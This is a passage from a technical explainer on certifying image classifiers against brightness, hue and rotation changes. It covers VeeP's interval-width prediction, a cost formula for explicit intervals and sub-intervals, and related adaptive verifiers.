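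### How VeeP predicts the next width

VeeP predicts whether a proof will succeed from a second quantity, sensitivity, which is the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's score minus its highest upper bound on any other class's score. The proof succeeds if sensitivity is positive. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen fit sensitivity with a constant plus an exponential function of the interval's width. They attribute this shape to the number of unstable neurons, which rises quickly as the interval widens.

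The sensitivity curve has three unknown constants, so VeeP needs three points to fit it. The first is at width zero, where the interval is a single image and running the network on it gives the exact value with almost no computation. The other two come from the two most recent verification runs, including failed ones, and VeeP shifts them up or down to allow for the change in the network's confidence since then. It then picks the width with the highest predicted velocity among those with positive predicted sensitivity.

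In one example, VeeP certifies an ImageNet photograph against brightness increases of up to 0.2. The first two interval widths are preset at 0.0001 and 0.001. Both pass, and from them VeeP predicts 0.0028 for the third, which also passes. VeeP sets each prediction slightly below the fitted value, and reduces it further if a narrower interval has just failed. It stops when an interval of width 0.00001 fails, and assumes that the network makes an error there. The failure doesn't prove that there is an error, but the certificate for the range before that interval is sound.

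### What VeeP gained

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with branch and bound and with an even grid on 14 combinations of network and image change, using 50 images for each. Most runs had a 90-minute limit on one GPU. The table gives the average certified range, as a share of the limit set by a grid search for errors, and the average time in minutes.

| Test | VeeP | Branch and bound | Even grid |
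|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 combinations | 96% in 29 | 74% in 54 | 73% in 62 |
| MNIST, brightness | 100% in 0.5 | 100% in 1.2 | 98% in 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 | 49% in 145 | 30% in 164 |
| ImageNet, hue | 78% in 41 | 25% in 67 | 37% in 68 |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93% in 65 | 17% in 83 | 52% in 71 |

The MNIST row is for a convolutional network. The brightness and contrast test on CIFAR-10 had three hours on eight GPUs.

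VeeP's advantage over the even grid was largest on the harder problems. The grid was a fair baseline because Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tuned its interval width beforehand. They searched for the widest interval that GPUPoly could prove at each of several places, then used the smallest of those widths.

In tests without a time limit on two networks and two image changes, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as the even grid. It took 1.2 times as long as an ideal greedy method that always picks the best next width, so better prediction of the next width could save little more time.

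Repeated halving can take about four times as long as starting with the widest provable intervals, even if all cycles take the same time. Suppose the widest provable interval has the same width everywhere. Halving may end with intervals barely more than half that width, which roughly doubles the number of intervals, and the failed attempts nearly double the number of cycles again. With GPUPoly, the failed attempts on wide intervals also take longer.

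These tests cover brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, but not rotation, and VeeP doesn't use sub-intervals.

### A cost formula for both numbers

With E explicit intervals and S sub-intervals in each, the total time is

E(c + S·i),

where c is the time for one certification cycle and i is the additional time for each sub-interval. In the rotation test by Singh and colleagues, c was about 1.5 seconds and i about 2.3 milliseconds. At these values, the sub-intervals take as long as the cycle itself when S is about 650.

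The formula is easier to use in terms of widths. If the whole range has width R, each explicit interval has width w and each sub-interval has width h, the total time is

R(c/w + i/h).

The first term depends only on the explicit width and the second only on the sub-interval width, so both widths should be as large as the proof allows.

Suppose the range is 110 degrees and the verifier uses explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees with 100 sub-intervals each. The formula gives 381 seconds. Doubling the number of sub-intervals raises this by 13%, to 431 seconds. Halving the explicit intervals instead, with 100 sub-intervals in each half, makes the sub-intervals equally narrow but doubles the time to 761 seconds. Adding sub-intervals is therefore the better option to try first.

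The break-even value of 650 applies only to that verifier, which merged the sub-intervals before passing them through the network. Semantify-NN also concretises every neuron on each sub-interval, which by the earlier operation counts could lower the break-even to between 280 and 540. The routine that bounds the rotation has a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues measured Semantify-NN's own routine at 0.13 seconds per sub-interval, which would lower the break-even to only about 12 with a cycle of 1.5 seconds.

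In the ten-image experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues, the average certified angle reached 50 degrees at five explicit widths. For each of these widths, the table lists the smallest tested number of sub-intervals that reached 50 degrees and the estimated time to cover 100 degrees with that setting.

| Explicit width | Sub-intervals | Cycles | Time if i = 2.3 ms | Time if i = 0.13 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
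| 0.3° | 5 | 334 | 505 s | 718 s |
| 0.5° | 8 | 200 | 304 s | 508 s |
| 0.8° | 15 | 125 | 192 s | 431 s |
| 1.0° | 15 | 100 | 153 s | 345 s |
| 1.2° | 20 | 84 | 130 s | 344 s |

If sub-intervals take little time, the widest setting is best and takes about a quarter as long as the narrowest. If each sub-interval takes 0.13 seconds, the last two settings tie. The certified angles are measured, but the times are estimates because c and i come from different networks and computers.

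In all five settings, the sub-intervals are about 0.06 degrees wide. At that width, 650 of them would span 39 degrees, but the widest explicit interval in the experiment was 3 degrees. With a fast rotation routine, widening the explicit interval makes the proof fail long before computing the sub-intervals takes up much of the time. Mohapatra and colleagues used 100 sub-intervals per half degree in their main experiment, which was probably more than this network needed.

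### A procedure for choosing them

The cost formula and the way the errors shrink suggest the following order of work.

1. Run a grid search to find the smallest change at which the network makes an error, which is the limit for any certificate.
2. Time one certification cycle and one sub-interval, to get c and i.
3. Pick a starting explicit width and a few test positions along the range, including some near the limit from step 1, where the margin is small.
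4. At each position, keep doubling the number of sub-intervals until the lower bound on the margin is positive or stops moving.
5. If the bound stops below zero, halve the explicit width but keep the sub-intervals as narrow as they were. If every position passes, try doubling the explicit width.
6. Cover the range with the widest setting that worked, and narrow the intervals only where a cycle fails.

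Mohapatra and colleagues worked in roughly this order, first using sub-intervals to widen each explicit interval enough to make the number of cycles manageable, then covering the range with explicit intervals. Their width of 0.5 degrees is a tested starting point for rotated digits on small networks. Nobody appears to have tested the doubling and halving rules in steps 4 and 5.

The last improvement in the bound helps to decide when to stop doubling. If the remaining error from the rotation layer halves each time, as it does at corners, all future doublings together can add only as much as the last one did. If a doubling raises the bound from −0.5 to −0.3, further doublings could bring it to about −0.1 at best, so the explicit interval has to be narrower. If the bound had risen from −0.3 to −0.1, it could still reach 0.1, and another doubling would be worth trying. On smooth curves the error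 falls to a quarter each time, so the remaining gain is a third of the last one.

This is a rule of thumb. The bound can improve suddenly when a neuron becomes stable, and a finer split can also loosen it slightly, so it is safer to check two doublings before stopping.

Each sub-interval has its own bound, so after a failed cycle, the next one has to cover only the sub-intervals that are still unproved. Slightly wider intervals should therefore be worth trying than in VeeP, which counts a failed run as no progress, though nobody appears to have tested this.

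The search can stop when the certified range is close to the limit from step 1, for example at the 90% that Mohapatra and colleagues reached on digits and traffic signs. The last few percent can take many cycles because the margin falls to zero as the change approaches a real error, so the intervals must shrink too.

### What a failed proof shows

If the bound stays below zero and barely changes as S increases, the remaining loss comes from the shared lines or from the averages of rotated images. Narrower explicit intervals reduce both losses.

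If the bound improves both with more sub-intervals and with narrower explicit intervals, the rotation layer may be the only cause. Halving an explicit interval without changing the number of sub-intervals (S) also halves the width of each sub-interval, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Halving the explicit interval and S together separates them because the sub-interval width stays the same. If the bound no longer improves, adding sub-intervals is the better option, and it takes less time than adding cycles.

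Splitting cannot verify a range in which the network makes an error. As an explicit interval shrinks to a single angle, the relaxation error disappears and the bound approaches the network's actual margin there. If the bound settles below zero as the intervals shrink around an angle, this therefore points to a real error, and running the network at that angle will confirm it.

### Learning the settings from earlier runs

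A verifier could also learn the interval width and the number of sub-intervals as it runs. The closest tested method is BaVerLy, from *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), which verifies robustness to small pixel changes around many different images. It analyses each image's region separately up to an intermediate layer, then verifies several regions in one joint run. BaVerLy has to choose how many regions to include in each run, much as implicit splitting requires choosing how many sub-intervals to include in each cycle.

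BaVerLy adapts proof velocity by counting the regions proved per second. For each batch size, it estimates this velocity and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Before each run, it draws a random value from each estimate and uses the size with the highest draw. It therefore tries sizes with uncertain estimates, but increasingly settles on the fast ones. On three MNIST networks, learning the size made verification 4.5, 1.5 and 1.6 times as fast as choosing it at random.

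How the regions were combined in a run mattered even more. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merged them into one box at the input, the verifier proved at most two of 100 images robust in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours. They suggest using BaVerLy on the parts of a split semantic range but don't test it there.

Another approach is to sample subproblems before choosing the split. CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), does this for attacks that may change a few pixels to any value. It tries random subproblems of each size, estimates how often verification succeeds and how long it takes, and uses these estimates to plan the split. It takes fewer samples once all samples at several sizes have failed.

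*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this planning to a choice between two kinds of split. With up to five changed pixels, its verifier proved 641 of 740 cases, while the strongest earlier tool proved 375. On one network, it proved 61 of 70 cases when it could use both kinds of split, 49 with only one kind and 56 with only the other. A rotation verifier could sample combinations of explicit interval width and number of sub-intervals in the same way, then pick the one with the lowest predicted time per certified degree.

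### With two or more parameters

If the verifier splits each of k parameters into E explicit intervals with S sub-intervals each, the total time becomes

Eᵏ(c + Sᵏ·i).

With the earlier values of c and i, the sub-intervals take as long as the cycle when each of two parameters has about 25 of them, or when each of three parameters has only 8 or 9. It therefore makes sense to use sub-intervals mainly for the parameter whose effect on pixel values is most nonlinear. When rotation is combined with brightness, for example, that parameter is the angle, because brightness changes a pixel's value linearly until the pixel reaches black or white.

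VeeP uses the same explicit interval width for every parameter, because predicting a separate width for each would be more complex. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested this with brightness and contrast together, and their implementation supports at most two parameters.

A verifier that splits one input at a time needs a rule for choosing which one. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) scores each input by its effect on the bounds of unstable neurons, and warns that neither the width of an input's range nor the network's gradient is a good guide to how much looseness the input causes. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) measures how strongly each input affects the size of the computed output set, and splits the one with the largest effect.

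Simulations can also show where to split. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) fits a statistical model to 1,000 simulations of a controller and uses it to predict where the safety property starts to fail. If the prediction for a region is uncertain, the method splits that region without calling the verifier first. A wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because every verdict still comes from the verifier.

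### With parallel hardware

If a machine can process many explicit intervals at once, using fewer than it can hold doesn't make the run finish sooner. Suppose a GPU can process 200 intervals in parallel, each as fast as it would run alone. Covering 100 degrees with 84 intervals of 1.2 degrees would then take about as long as with 200 intervals of 0.5 degrees, and the narrower intervals are easier to verify. Once there are more intervals than the machine can hold, the total time grows with their number.

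Faster software can also change the break-even number of sub-intervals. If an image verifier's cycle became 5.4 times as fast while i stayed the same, the break-even would fall from 650 sub-intervals to about 120. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* reports that speed-up for small controllers. Speeding up only the rotation routine would raise the break-even.

VeeP is harder to run in parallel on a single range because each prediction depends on earlier runs. A user could divide the range into a few long stretches and run VeeP on each, or verify several images at once. For a certified radius, work on stretches far from the original image may be wasted, since they count only if every closer stretch is verified.
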